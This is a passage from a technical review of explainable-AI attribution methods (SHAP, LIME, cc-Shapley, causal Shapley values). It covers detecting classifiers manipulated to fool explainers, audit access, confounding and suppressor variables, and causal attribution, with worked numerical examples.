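$$s = \frac{d_{\text{other}}}{d_{\text{other}} + d_{\text{same}}},$$

where $d_{\text{same}}$ is the typical distance to nearby real cases with the same answer and $d_{\text{other}}$ is the distance to those with the opposite answer. Suppose that the model approves a made-up applicant whose approved neighbours are at a distance of 4 and whose refused neighbours are at a distance of 1. The score is $1/5$, which is suspiciously low. One procedure discards such queries and draws new ones. Another compares the scores of made-up inputs with those of real ones and flags the whole model if the gap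 is large.

The examiner needs only the model's final decisions, plus a representative data set that the owner did not supply. The approach worked on all three data sets, but the gaps show how narrow the margin can be:

| Explainer | Gap for honest models | Gap for manipulated models |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.07 to 0.11 | 0.12 to 0.30 |
| SHAP | −0.05 to 0.00 | 0.12 to 0.25 |

For SHAP, any threshold between 0.00 and 0.12 separates the unmanipulated models from the manipulated ones. For LIME, only a threshold between 0.11 and 0.12 does, and nobody would know that in advance. The table also covers only three unmanipulated models and five manipulated ones per explainer. An unmanipulated model with abrupt interactions could plausibly produce strange outputs on unusual inputs, so a large gap justifies investigation but doesn't prove manipulation.

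Discarding suspicious queries repaired explanations. In the worst COMPAS case for LIME, a measure of agreement with the features the model used had fallen from 0.31 to 0.10, and the defence restored it to 0.31. For SHAP, the same measure had fallen only from 0.29 to 0.24 and recovered to 0.26.

### Combining explainers

In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) multiply each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score, reasoning that the two methods fail under different conditions. SHAP starts to fail when a manipulated model is only moderately good at telling made-up inputs from real ones, but it gets worse gradually. LIME keeps working until the model is better at telling them apart, then fails suddenly.

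On COMPAS, the only data set tested, the product's accuracy stayed above 0.8 until the manipulated model's F1 score for spotting made-up inputs reached about 0.75 (1 would be perfect), then declined gradually. But each of these models was designed to fool either LIME or SHAP. A determined owner would build one designed to fool both, and Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the product against such a model.

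The product is also hard to interpret. If LIME and SHAP give debt scores of $-30$ and $-28$, their product is $+840$, so debt appears to help the applicant. If either method gives a feature a score of zero, the product is zero too. The products may help to rank features by size, but they don't satisfy completeness and their signs are unreliable.

### Explaining recorded decisions

The strongest recovery figures come from a method that sends the model no new inputs at all. Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rule of Thumb*, fit a single additive model to recorded inputs and outputs:

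$$C(x) \approx F\Bigl(\sum_{j \in J} f_j(x_j) + G\Bigr).$$

Here $C$ is the model being examined, $G$ is a constant, and $F$ converts the sum to a probability when the output is a class. During fitting, the software repeatedly hides random features, and $J$ is the set that remains visible. The score $f_j(x_j)$ measures how much knowing feature $j$ should change a guess about the model's output.

Rule of Thumb doesn't use a model's outputs on made-up inputs, so manipulating those outputs can't affect it. In ten experiments with manipulated models for credit and criminal justice, it ranked the sensitive feature first in more than 89% of cases in every experiment, and in 100% of cases in six of them. LIME and SHAP ranked that feature first in at most 5% of cases, with one exception.

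The scores, however, show which features predict the model's output, not what happens when someone changes a feature. Like conditional Shapley values, they can therefore be nonzero for a feature that the model ignores. The additive form can also miss features that the model uses. Suppose a model approves applicants who have exactly one of two independent attributes, and half of applicants have each attribute. Neither attribute alone predicts the decision, so both score zero.

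Rawal and colleagues removed the correlation between age and diabetes from the data for a diabetes model. Rule of Thumb then gave age almost no importance, which they count as a success, while SHAP and LIME still gave it some. Giving age any importance is an error for someone studying diabetes, but if the trained model did respond to age, the SHAP and LIME results were correct about the model.

Examiners who can't query a system often train a stand-in model on its recorded outputs and explain that instead. Rawal and colleagues repeated an audit of Amazon's product rankings with several stand-ins, whose accuracies ranged from 0.69 to 0.72. The SHAP explanations differed between stand-ins, so Amazon could have blamed any unwelcome finding on the examiner's choice of stand-in. Rule of Thumb avoids this weakness by working directly from the records. Like the original audit, it found that being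 an Amazon brand was the most important feature. It also found that whether Amazon itself sold the product was important.

### Testing the background data

None of this helps much if the owner has picked a misleading background sample. Laberge and colleagues considered an auditor who has the model's outputs for the owner's entire data set but sees full records only for a sample the owner selects. The auditor runs two statistical tests to check whether the sample's outputs look like a random draw from all the outputs.

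The tests raised false alarms in no more than 5% of cases on honest samples. They also detected an older form of manipulation that produced unrealistic data. But across four data sets, they consistently missed carefully selected samples.

In the toy lender example, such tests can't detect a change of background applicant. A background applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 10 gets 550 points, and so does one with an income of 46 and a debt of 14. Replacing the first with the second leaves the outputs identical, but for the applicant with an income of 50 and a debt of 20, it changes the income score from $+20$ to $+8$ and the debt score from $-30$ to $-18$.

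Comparing the features as well as the outputs would catch this swap, although an examiner checking many features in a small sample could still miss subtler ones. A better safeguard is for the examiner to draw the rows at random from the full data. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) notes that measures used in audits without explanations, such as the difference in approval rates between groups, also depend on the sample.

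### What an outside examiner can conclude

Laberge and colleagues describe an audit in which the examiner already knows that the model favours one group. The company replies that the gap comes from legitimate features, such as physical strength in a job that involves heavy lifting, and offers SHAP scores as proof. This claim is hard to check because sex and strength are correlated, so real cases may not separate them. The examiner can use made-up cases to separate them, but the company never has to make real decisions about made-up people.

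Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, conclude that explanations computed after the fact can't certify that a decision process is fair without causal assumptions or a different model design. Such explanations can still help detect unfairness. An examiner who sees heavy reliance on race in a properly computed explanation has reason to investigate further, but learns very little from a near-zero score for race in an explanation supplied by the model's owner.

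Reproducing an explanation's numbers provides less assurance than it seems to. An examiner who reruns SHAP with the owner's background rows can confirm the arithmetic, but not whether those rows were a sound choice. Replaying past decisions through the model confirms that it treats those cases as it did before, but doesn't show how it responds to made-up cases.

Better access supports stronger conclusions:

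- With query access and an independent, representative data set, the examiner can choose the background rows and screen the answers.
- With complete records of real decisions, the examiner can measure gaps between groups and find out which features predict the outcome. Rawal and colleagues read Article 74 of the EU's AI Act as giving regulators access to test data and outputs, but not always the ability to obtain new predictions.
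- With the code and weights, the examiner can look for a separate rule that applies only to unusual inputs.

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much access to a model's internals helps auditors. In one task, an auditor had to tell whether a developer had reported a model's real response to a query or its response to a different input. Internal access was decisive in this task, and the early hidden layers helped most. More data and computing power mattered more than internal access for estimating the gap between two groups' average predictions.

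The experiments on these two tasks used small classifiers trained for the purpose, and swapping responses is not the same as building a model that behaves differently on made-up inputs. Goyal and colleagues also treat their figures as lower bounds, since a better auditing method might achieve more with the same access. Still, a company's offer of unlimited queries in place of internal access may be adequate for an examiner who wants to measure a gap in outcomes but inadequate for one who suspects that the answers are false.

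## Why an important feature need not affect the outcome

A company can explain its model honestly and accurately and still mislead people about what to do. A model trained to predict an outcome learns to use whatever correlates with that outcome, and many things correlate with an outcome without affecting it. Someone who acts on the explanation may therefore change the prediction without changing the outcome.

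### Causes, consequences and shared causes

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) distinguish three reasons why a feature may predict a disease. The feature may cause the disease, as a genetic mutation can. The disease may cause the feature, as when it changes the shape of an organ on a scan. Or something else may affect both, which statisticians call confounding. A postcode, for example, may predict loan defaults because household wealth affects both where people live and whether they repay. The postcode is a proxy for wealth, so moving house would not make a borrower more likely to repay.

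These differences can be invisible in the data. Suppose a feature $X$ and an outcome $Y$ are each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and have a correlation of 0.8. The best prediction is $f = 0.8x$, however the correlation arose. Every complete attribution method then gives $X$ a score of $+0.8$ at $x = 1$, with the average as the baseline.

| Source of the correlation | Score at $x = 1$ | Average change in $Y$ if someone raises $X$ from 0 to 1 |
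|---|---|---|
| $X$ affects $Y$ | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| $Y$ affects $X$ | +0.8 | 0 |
| Something else affects both | +0.8 | 0 |

The model, the data and the attribution are identical in all three rows, so collecting more data of the same kind would not help. An analyst needs to know something about how the data were generated.

A model can often predict well from a feature that is confounded with the outcome or is a consequence of it. Clark and colleagues imagine a genetic disposition that causes both the symptoms of a disease and a visible change on a scan. A model could diagnose the disease from the scan, and it would probably work for new groups of patients because the biology stays the same. If the shared cause is instead a photographer who mostly takes pictures of dogs and watermarks the pictures, a model that relies on the watermark will fail on other people's pictures.

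Even a stable association between a feature and an outcome is not enough to conclude that changing the feature will change the outcome. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) point out that treating a symptom changes the output of a model that uses it, but need not affect the underlying condition. They consider it irresponsible to use advice about changing a model's output to try to change the real outcome.

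### A breakfast that seems to prevent diabetes

A feature can get a large score even if it has no association with the outcome at all. In Martin and Haufe's blood test, the glucose reading is

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U.$$

As before, $C$ is the amount of carbohydrates in the patient's breakfast, $U$ is noise, and 15% of patients have diabetes ($Y = 1$). Breakfast and diabetes are independent, so breakfast alone doesn't help predict the disease.

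Once the glucose reading is known, breakfast matters a great deal. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(Y = 1 \mid G, C) \approx \sigma\bigl(0.4\,(G - 0.4\,C - 109.3)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

The formula subtracts breakfast's contribution from the reading and compares the rest with 109.3. That threshold is a little above 105, the midpoint between the healthy and diabetic averages of 85 and 125, because diabetes is the rarer condition. For a reading of 130, the results are:

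| Carbohydrates | Average healthy reading | Average diabetic reading | Probability of diabetes at a reading of 130 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 g | 93 | 133 | 99% |
| 60 g | 109 | 149 | 21% |
| 110 g | 129 | 169 | 0.01% |

After a small breakfast, only diabetes plausibly explains a reading of 130. After a huge one, the breakfast explains it.

Glucose is a collider here, meaning that two arrows point into it along a path in the causal graph. Two independent causes of a collider become associated among cases with the same value of it, an effect called collider bias. For example, among patients with a glucose reading of 130, those who ate less are more likely to have diabetes, though this is not true of patients in general.

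Carbohydrates are a suppressor variable, which means they help the prediction by removing irrelevant variation from another feature. Here, they remove the part of the glucose reading that comes from breakfast. Definitions of the term differ, and Martin and Haufe include any feature connected to the target by a path through a collider, even though some of these features also predict the target by themselves.

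Now take a model that predicts diabetes as well as these two features allow. The conditional Shapley value for carbohydrates is

$$\phi_C = \tfrac12\bigl[P(Y{=}1 \mid C) - P(Y{=}1)\bigr] + \tfrac12\bigl[P(Y{=}1 \mid G, C) - P(Y{=}1 \mid G)\bigr].$$

The first bracket is zero because breakfast and diabetes are independent. In the second, the probability of diabetes given only a reading of 130 is 0.18. Carbohydrates therefore score $\tfrac12(0.99 - 0.18) = +0.41$ after 20 g and $\tfrac12(0.00 - 0.18) = -0.09$ after 110 g. Anyone who reads these scores as effects will conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

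### Intervening on the other features

Martin and Haufe's remedy, cc-Shapley (short for "causal context Shapley"), changes how the calculation treats the features that are already known. Instead of observing their values, it sets them from outside:

$$\phi^{cc}_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\Bigl(\mathbb{E}\bigl[Y \mid X_i, do(X_S)\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[Y \mid do(X_S)\bigr]\Bigr).$$

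The weights are the same as in Shapley's formula. Only the other features, those in $S$, are intervened on, while the feature being scored is still observed.

For carbohydrates, the second bracket becomes

$$P(Y{=}1 \mid C, do(G = 130)) - P(Y{=}1 \mid do(G = 130)) = 0.15 - 0.15 = 0.$$

Forcing the meter to show 130 deletes both arrows into glucose. The reading then carries no information about breakfast or diabetes, so breakfast is again uninformative about diabetes. Both halves of the carbohydrate score are therefore zero, whatever the patient ate.

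The score for glucose stays the same because no arrow points into carbohydrates, so intervening on carbohydrates gives the same probabilities as observing them.

| Score at a reading of 130 | After 20 g | After 110 g |
|---|---|---|
| Carbohydrates, conditional Shapley | +0.41 | −0.09 |
| Carbohydrates, cc-Shapley | 0 | 0 |
| Glucose, both methods | +0.44 | −0.06 |

The method still uses what the patient ate, but it gives the credit to glucose. As a result, completeness no longer holds. After 20 g, the predicted probability is 0.84 above average, but the cc-Shapley values add up to only 0.44. Martin and Haufe accept this loss because their correction requires treating the scored feature differently from the others.

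Even the corrected scores are not advice. Glucose scores $+0.44$ although changing the meter reading cures nobody. cc-Shapley removes a spurious association between breakfast and diabetes, but it deliberately keeps the real association between diabetes and its consequence. (Some other causal methods also intervene on the feature being scored, and they give both features zero here.)

### Other data, and the need for a causal graph

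Martin and Haufe also drew 3,000 random linear causal models, each with eight features and a target. They measured how the regression coefficient of one feature changed when they took a second feature into account. If the second feature acted almost entirely as a collider, observing it usually changed the coefficient a lot, while intervening on it left the coefficient unchanged. An algorithm inferred the causal graphs from the data alone, but it is designed for linear relations with non-normal noise, which is the kind of data they had generated.

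Another simulation used a nonlinear model in which a higher body mass index (BMI) raises the risk of diabetes, from 12% at a BMI of 25 to 27% at a BMI of 35. Under ordinary Shapley values, a high BMI still counted as evidence against diabetes, because the model included two blood-sugar measurements that are colliders, meaning that both BMI and diabetes affect them. With cc-Shapley, a high BMI correctly counted as evidence for diabetes.

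The only real data came from a study of proteins in cells. Martin and Haufe predicted the level of one protein, PKA, from seven others. Many high values of two of these, PKC and P38, got negative ordinary scores, although PKC on its own had a slight positive association with PKA. The cc-Shapley values were closer to the stand-alone associations. This is weaker evidence than the simulations, because nobody knows the right scores for these proteins and cc-Shapley tends by design to stay close to stand-alone associations.

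The method requires much more knowledge and computation than an ordinary attribution. The analyst must know the causal graph, which usually takes expert knowledge, and then estimate each variable's rule from data. Martin and Haufe also assume that no hidden factor affects several of the variables, which they call an oversimplification in most cases. Each variable must mean the same thing in every case, which rules out raw pixels, since the same pixel may show an ear in one photograph and grass in the next. The analyst must also fit models for every combination of a feature and a set of other features, or about 10 million combinations for 20 features.

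A wrong graph can reintroduce the original error. Suppose an analyst believes that breakfast and glucose both cause diabetes. Nothing in the data contradicts this, because a graph with an arrow between every pair of variables can fit any data. Under that graph, the cc-Shapley value for 110 g of carbohydrates at a glucose reading of 130 is about $-0.19$, which is further from zero than the ordinary score of $-0.09$.

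### The case for giving carbohydrates a score

One can object that the ordinary score of $-0.09$ was correct, because the model's formula contains $C$ and, at a fixed glucose reading, a larger $C$ lowers the predicted probability. Sundararajan and colleagues even required attribution methods to give a feature a nonzero score if an input differs from the baseline only in that feature and gets a different prediction.

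A score of zero would also mislead a developer who wants to remove unused inputs. With both features, the best possible classifier for the breakfast data misclassifies about 1.5% of patients, but the error rate rises to 5.0% without carbohydrates.

Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, argue that no single definition of importance is correct. They separate several meanings of "irrelevant" that people often run together. Applied to the breakfast example, their distinctions give the following answers:

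| Question | Carbohydrates | Glucose |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model's output depend on the feature? | Yes | Yes |
| Is the feature associated with diabetes on its own? | No | Yes |
| Does it add information once the other feature is known? | Yes | Yes |
| Would the best predictions be worse without it? | Yes | Yes |
| Would changing it change who has diabetes? | No | No |

The ordinary Shapley value and cc-Shapley give conflicting results for carbohydrates because each answers a different question on this list. Raskutti and colleagues conclude that researchers should not substitute one method for another, or compare their performance, unless both target the same notion of relevance.

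Haufe and colleagues reply that the phrase "the model uses this feature" is less clear than it sounds. In the breakfast example, the formula includes carbohydrates to cancel breakfast's effect on the glucose reading. Editing only the carbohydrate figure in the file changes the output. But if the patient actually eats another 50 g, the glucose reading rises by 20 points, the formula subtracts the same 20 points, and the output stays the same.

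Suppose a written test scores non-native speakers 5 points lower than equally able native speakers. A model that uses the test to predict job performance well will add the 5 points back, and an attribution will then show that the model uses native language. An auditor might take that as evidence of discrimination, even though the model is correcting for the test's bias. The attribution alone doesn't show whether a model penalises a group or cancels a penalty already in the data.

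### Should importance require an association with the outcome?

Haufe and several co-authors have argued for years that suppressors should get no importance. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) argued that the features a method highlights should be statistically related to the prediction target. Haufe and colleagues call this the statistical association property, meaning that a feature $X_i$ gets a non-zero score only if $X_i$ and the outcome $Y$ are not independent.

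Many standard methods give importance to features that carry no information about the outcome on their own, even for the simplest models. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives an example with two features, $x_1 = s + d$ and $x_2 = d$, where $s$ is the signal and $d$ is a disturbance. The model $x_1 - x_2$ recovers the signal perfectly. Its weights are 1 and $-1$, so the two features look equally important, although $x_2$, called a suppressor, contains only the disturbance. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) derives formulas for common methods on a similar two-feature problem. According to Haufe and colleagues, LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients were among the methods that gave importance to the suppressor.

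Haufe and colleagues add that a linear model can give a suppressor an arbitrarily large weight. In their example, $X_1$ is the target, which is $-1$ or 1, plus noise with standard deviation $s_1$. $X_2$ is only noise, with standard deviation $s_2$ and correlation $c$ with the noise in $X_1$. The best weight for $X_2$ is $-c\,s_1/s_2$ times the weight for $X_1$, which can be any size. But an attribution score also depends on how far the feature usually is from its average. The typical size of $X_2$'s marginal Shapley value, relative to that of $X_1$, is

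$$\frac{|c|\,s_1}{\sqrt{1 + s_1^2}},$$

which is always less than 1. In this example, the suppressor can look almost as important as the informative feature, but not more important on average.

The association requirement is sensible for someone who screens features for possible links to a disease. Without it, a doctor who sees age highlighted might infer that the disease is more common in older people, when the model needs age only because normal blood pressure rises with it. But the requirement is too strict as a general rule. If an outcome follows the same rule as the earlier model that approves applicants with exactly one of two attributes, neither attribute alone is associated with the outcome. Both would therefore score zero, although together they determine the outcome completely. A scientist might hope to discover exactly this kind of unknown interaction.

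Scoring each feature separately has the same problem, and Martin and Haufe reject that approach because it ignores interactions. If the two attributes cause the outcome, cc-Shapley gives each a score of $+\tfrac14$ or $-\tfrac14$. This violates the association requirement, but doing so seems right in this case. Martin and Haufe's proof that cc-Shapley meets the requirement excludes such cases by assuming that variables connected in the causal graph are also statistically dependent.

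*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* says that it is hard to estimate how much suppressors distort explanations in practice, and that the effect may differ considerably between fields. It recommends that researchers run simulations in which the data are realistic for their field and they know which features matter.

### Watermarks and the salience of features

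Those arguing over suppressors assume that a high score at least reflects something the model learned. Clark and colleagues tested this by training networks on three versions of a collection of 4,800 cat photographs and 4,800 dog photographs. In the confounded version, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs, so it helped distinguish the two. In the balanced version, it appeared on half of each, and the plain version had no watermarks.

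The networks learned different things. The AUROC scores below measure how well each one tells dogs from cats.

| Training images | Tested on confounded images | Tested on balanced images | Tested on plain images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Plain | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

A network trained on confounded images relied on the watermark, since its performance collapsed when the watermark no longer predicted the class. A network trained on balanced images performed about equally well in every test. An attribution that reveals what a network has learned should therefore give the watermark much more importance for the first network than for the second.

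Clark and colleagues computed saliency maps with five methods, including Integrated Gradients, a gradient-based version of SHAP and two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation. They divided the average absolute score in the watermark's area by the average for the whole image. The ratio was around 2 when the test image had a watermark and around 1 when it didn't, regardless of how the network had been trained. Across all networks, the presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this ratio, while the difference between confounded and balanced training explained only 2% to 3%. An edge detector that uses no network produced similar maps.

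They conclude that the scores mainly reflect salience, or how much a structure stands out in the image. A second experiment, with 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, supports this. Brightening an image raised the importance that four of the five methods assigned to its lightness, and darkening it lowered that importance, whether or not lightness had been a clue during training.

Part of the explanation is that the arithmetic of Integrated Gradients with a black baseline favours bright pixels. Clark and colleagues reversed the coding so that dark pixels had the high numbers, while the picture looked exactly the same to a person. The watermark then lowered the ratio for the SHAP variant, for one version of relevance propagation and, in most cases, for Integrated Gradients.

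The comparison between confounded and balanced training is the most damaging result. The high scores from networks that had never seen a watermark are less clearly wrong, because the unfamiliar watermarks lowered those networks' AUROC from 0.90 to 0.87 on balanced images. The experiments used only one type of network and default settings, and left out LIME and the sampling versions of SHAP. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that what a network learned still had a small, statistically significant effect.

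These results cast doubt on a famous success. In 2019 Lapuschkin and colleagues used relevance propagation on a network that classified images of horses and cars, and the map highlighted a photographer's watermark that appeared mostly on one class. The network may well have relied on the watermark, but Clark and colleagues' results suggest that the map would have highlighted a watermark even if the network had ignored it, so the highlighting was a reason to investigate rather than evidence of reliance.

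### How often researchers misread the scores

Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, reviewed 181 business papers that made substantive use of SHAP or LIME, including 56 from leading journals. About 42.5% of the 181 treated the scores as evidence about relationships in the data, not just about the model. One paper took SHAP scores to show which smartphone features customers prefer. Another took them to show what drives hotel guests' satisfaction and recommended actions to managers on that basis. A third promoted machine learning with SHAP as an "alternative to OLS", the standard regression method in economics.

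Researchers who misread their attribution scores may still reach a true conclusion. To find out how risky this is, Wang and colleagues simulated data with known relationships and checked whether SHAP and LIME recovered the direction of each feature's effect and the ranking of the features. The explanations often looked accurate on average, but some were badly wrong even when the model predicted well. The main problem in the data was correlation between features. Another problem was that equally accurate models can rely on different features, so an explanation may depend on which model the researcher happened to train.

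Wang and colleagues suggest training several equally accurate models and comparing their explanations. In their simulations, agreement between the explanations was a good sign that the ranking was right. But agreement cannot rule out the errors described above, because every accurate model of the breakfast data must use carbohydrates, and every accurate model of a disease may use its symptoms.

Rawal and colleagues describe an emerging routine in the natural sciences, where researchers collect data, train a model and explain its predictions to learn about the phenomenon itself. They warn that SHAP and LIME sometimes lead these researchers to incorrect hypotheses. Together the two methods have over 100,000 citations, but this count does not measure how often researchers draw wrong conclusions.

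Wang and colleagues would use SHAP and LIME only to propose hypotheses, which researchers would then test by other means. Some researchers already word their findings accordingly. *Machine learning algorithms for predicting glycemic control and weight loss outcomes*, a study of patients taking GLP-1 drugs, cautions that its highest-scoring predictors may be markers of disease severity rather than causes of how well the drug works. A doctor could use such markers to decide which patients to monitor more closely, but not what to change to make the drug work better.

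## Attribution methods that use a causal model

People can't learn which features to change from a model trained only to predict, so several attribution methods add causal knowledge from outside the model, usually as a causal graph. Some of these methods measure how the model's output responds to a change in one input, others follow a change in a real feature through the features it affects, and a few estimate the effect on the real outcome.

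### From one input to the output

In 2019 Chattopadhyay and colleagues published what Khademi and Honavar (2020), in *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models*, call the first causal approach to attributing a neural network's output to its inputs. The method translates a trained network into an equivalent causal model and estimates each input's average causal effect within it. For two settings $t$ and $t'$ of input $i$, that effect is

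$$\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(X_i = t)] - \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(X_i = t')].$$

In the home-and-guarantor model, $2a + b + ab$, suppose that half of all applicants have a guarantor, whether or not they own a home. Setting $a$ to 1 for everyone gives an average output of 3, and setting it to 0 gives 0.5, so owning a home has an average effect of 2.5. The calculation needs no causal knowledge about homes or guarantors. But Chattopadhyay and colleagues' translation needs the network's structure and weights, and it works only for neural networks.

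Khademi and Honavar removed both restrictions. They reasoned that an equivalent causal model can't contain information the network lacks, and conjectured that a large enough sample of inputs and outputs would therefore be sufficient. They estimate the effect of each input in turn, as if it were a medical treatment. They weight the sample so that the input is no longer related to the other inputs, then fit a model of the output to the weighted sample. If the estimated effect isn't statistically significant, the input scores zero. They tried the method on deep networks for a simulated problem, handwritten digits and the severity of Parkinson's disease.

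Estimates like these usually depend on the assumption that no unmeasured factor affects both the treatment and the outcome. That is a minor worry here, because the analyst sees every input the model receives. A bigger problem is that some inputs may not vary independently. If income and debt always rise together in the sample, no weighting can separate their effects. An analyst who can query the model could avoid this by changing only the income and running the model again, although the altered inputs might be unrealistic.

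Individual effects can also cancel out when averaged. In the earlier model that approves applicants with exactly one of two independent attributes, gaining either attribute helps half of the applicants and hurts the other half, so each attribute's average effect is zero.

ReX, a tool for explaining image classifiers, builds on the theory of actual causation, which is about causes in a single case. If a lender approves anyone with a home or a guarantor, and an applicant has both, removing either one alone leaves the decision unchanged, so a simple what-if test identifies neither as a cause. Halpern and Pearl's definition of a cause allows other changes first. After the guarantor is removed, removing the home changes the decision, so the home counts as a cause. Its degree of responsibility is $1/(1+k)$, where $k$ is the smallest number of other changes required. Here $k$ is 1, so the responsibility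 is $\tfrac12$.

ReX hides parts of an image to estimate how responsible each part is for the label. It then uses the resulting ranking to search for a small set of pixels that is enough to produce the label. ReX does not need a causal graph or the network's weights, but its results can depend on what replaces the hidden pixels.

### Credit for effects that pass through other features

Causal Shapley values, which Heskes and colleagues introduced, keep Shapley's formula and use the value function

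$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr].$$

Janzing and colleagues also define the marginal version as an intervention, but theirs changes only the values entered into the model. Heskes and colleagues' intervention changes the person's actual features, so the missing features respond as the causal graph predicts.

A short causal chain shows the difference. Suppose education ($x_1$) raises income ($x_2$), and a lender's model, $f = 10x_2$, uses only income. Both features average zero, and someone with education $x_1$ has an expected income of $0.8x_1$. The applicant has $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 1$.

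| Known features | Marginal value | Conditional value | Causal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Education | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Income | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Both | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The marginal Shapley values are 0 for education and 10 for income, because the model never reads education. The causal values are

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(8 - 0) + \tfrac12(10 - 10) = 4, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(10 - 0) + \tfrac12(10 - 8) = 6.$$

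The conditional values are also 4 and 6, but they match the causal values only because education affects income. Suppose instead that higher earners can afford more education, and education has no effect on income. Raising someone's education then leaves their income unchanged, so the causal values become 0 and 10. They are also 0 and 10 if parental wealth affects both features and neither affects the other. The conditional values are 4 and 6 in all three cases, since the correlation is the same.

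Frye, Rowat and Feige had already proposed asymmetric Shapley values, which use the conditional value function but include only the orders in which causes come before their effects. In the chain, education always comes first, so it gets 8 and income gets 2. This version credits the root cause with all of its indirect effect. When parental wealth explains the correlation, however, neither feature comes first, so the scores return to 4 and 6 and education gets credit for an effect it doesn't have.

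Heskes and colleagues also split each contribution into a direct and an indirect part. Suppose that the calculation has already set the features in $S$ and now sets feature $i$, and let $R$ be the remaining features. The two parts are

$$\text{direct} = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, x_i, X_R) \mid do(x_S)] - \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(x_S)],$$

$$\text{indirect} = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, x_i, X_R) \mid do(x_S, x_i)] - \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, x_i, X_R) \mid do(x_S)].$$

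The direct part measures the effect of changing the model's input for feature $i$ while the distribution of the other features stays the same. The indirect part measures the further effect of letting the other features change in response. In the chain, education's score is entirely indirect and income's is entirely direct. Marginal Shapley values have no indirect part.

In the toy lender's model, $500 + 2 \cdot \text{income} - 3 \cdot \text{debt}$, income contributes both directly and indirectly, through debt. As before, each extra $1,000 of income reduces debt by $500. The applicant has an income of 50 and a debt of 20, compared with averages of 40 and 10. Income's direct contribution is always $+20$. Its indirect contribution is $+15$ if the calculation sets income before debt and 0 if it sets debt first, so the average is $+7.5$. The causal Shapley value is therefore $+27.5$ for income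 and $-37.5$ for debt.

Earning $10,000 more would raise the applicant's score by 35 points. A causal Shapley value does not measure this effect of changing a feature, even when the graph is correct, because averaging over feature orders gives part of the indirect effect to the feature that transmits it.

Heskes and colleagues trained a model to predict daily bike rentals in Washington, D.C., from the long-term trend, the season and the weather. On 10 October and 3 December 2012, the temperature was about 13°C, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Marginal values attributed both predictions mostly to temperature, although 13°C is cool for early October and warm for December. Asymmetric values heavily emphasised the season, and causal values credited both season and temperature. Nobody knows the correct split, and Heskes and colleagues leave it to future user studies to test whether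 causal values serve people better.

The example also shows how much causal knowledge the method requires. Heskes and colleagues put the features into groups and ordered the groups as trend, then season, then weather, without specifying every arrow. Within each group, the analyst must say whether the features are correlated because they share a hidden cause or because they affect one another, since setting one feature changes the others only if they affect one another. The calculation also needs the distribution of the missing features, which Heskes and colleagues estimated by assuming that all the features together follow a normal distribution.

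### Learning the graph from data

Ng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal SHAP*, try to infer the causal graph from data so that an expert doesn't have to supply it. Their method starts with the PC algorithm, which connects every pair of variables and then deletes a connection if statistical tests indicate that the two variables are independent once certain others are known. It then turns as many of the remaining connections into arrows as the data allow. A second algorithm, IDA, estimates the strength of each arrow. The method multiplies the strengths along each path from a feature to the outcome and adds the products to get the feature's total causal effect, $W_i$.

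Causal SHAP computes a Shapley value $\phi_i$ by letting missing features respond according to the learned graph. It then weights that value by the feature's causal strength and rescales all the scores to restore completeness:

$$\phi_i^{\text{final}} = \gamma_i\phi_i \cdot \frac{f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]}{\sum_j \gamma_j\phi_j}, \qquad \gamma_i = \frac{|W_i|}{\sum_j |W_j|}.$$

The rescaling can reverse the signs. Suppose that the toy lender's two features are independent, so the Shapley values are $+20$ for income and $-30$ for debt, and that the causal weights are 0.7 and 0.3. The weighted scores are $+14$ and $-9$, which sum to $+5$. To make them sum to $-10$, the method multiplies both by $-2$, giving $-28$ for income and $+18$ for debt. An above-average income now counts against the applicant, and an above-average debt counts in their favour. If the weights were 0.6 and 0.4, the weighted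 scores would sum to zero and the rescaling would require dividing by zero.

Weighting $\phi_i$ by $W_i$ also combines a description of the model with a description of the real outcome. A feature with no causal path to the outcome therefore scores zero even if the model relies on it heavily, so Causal SHAP is unsuitable for checking what a model uses.

In one of Ng and colleagues' simulations, smoking and stress raised the risk of lung cancer and also made people drink more coffee, but coffee itself had no effect on the risk. The PC algorithm recovered the causal graph. Causal SHAP gave coffee a score of 0, while KernelSHAP gave it 1.95. The reference scores, which were SHAP scores computed without coffee, were 5.22 for smoking and 0.25 for stress. Causal SHAP gave 5.35 and 0.26, closer than any of the five alternatives. (Most of the published "root mean squared errors" are actually sums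 of squared errors, but this doesn't change which method came first.) In a second simulation, about heart disease, Causal SHAP was again the closest overall, although it gave sleep 2.24 when the reference score was 3.64.

Those reference scores come from a smaller set of features, so they show what SHAP would give if someone had already removed the misleading ones. They don't show that KernelSHAP was wrong about a model that did use coffee.

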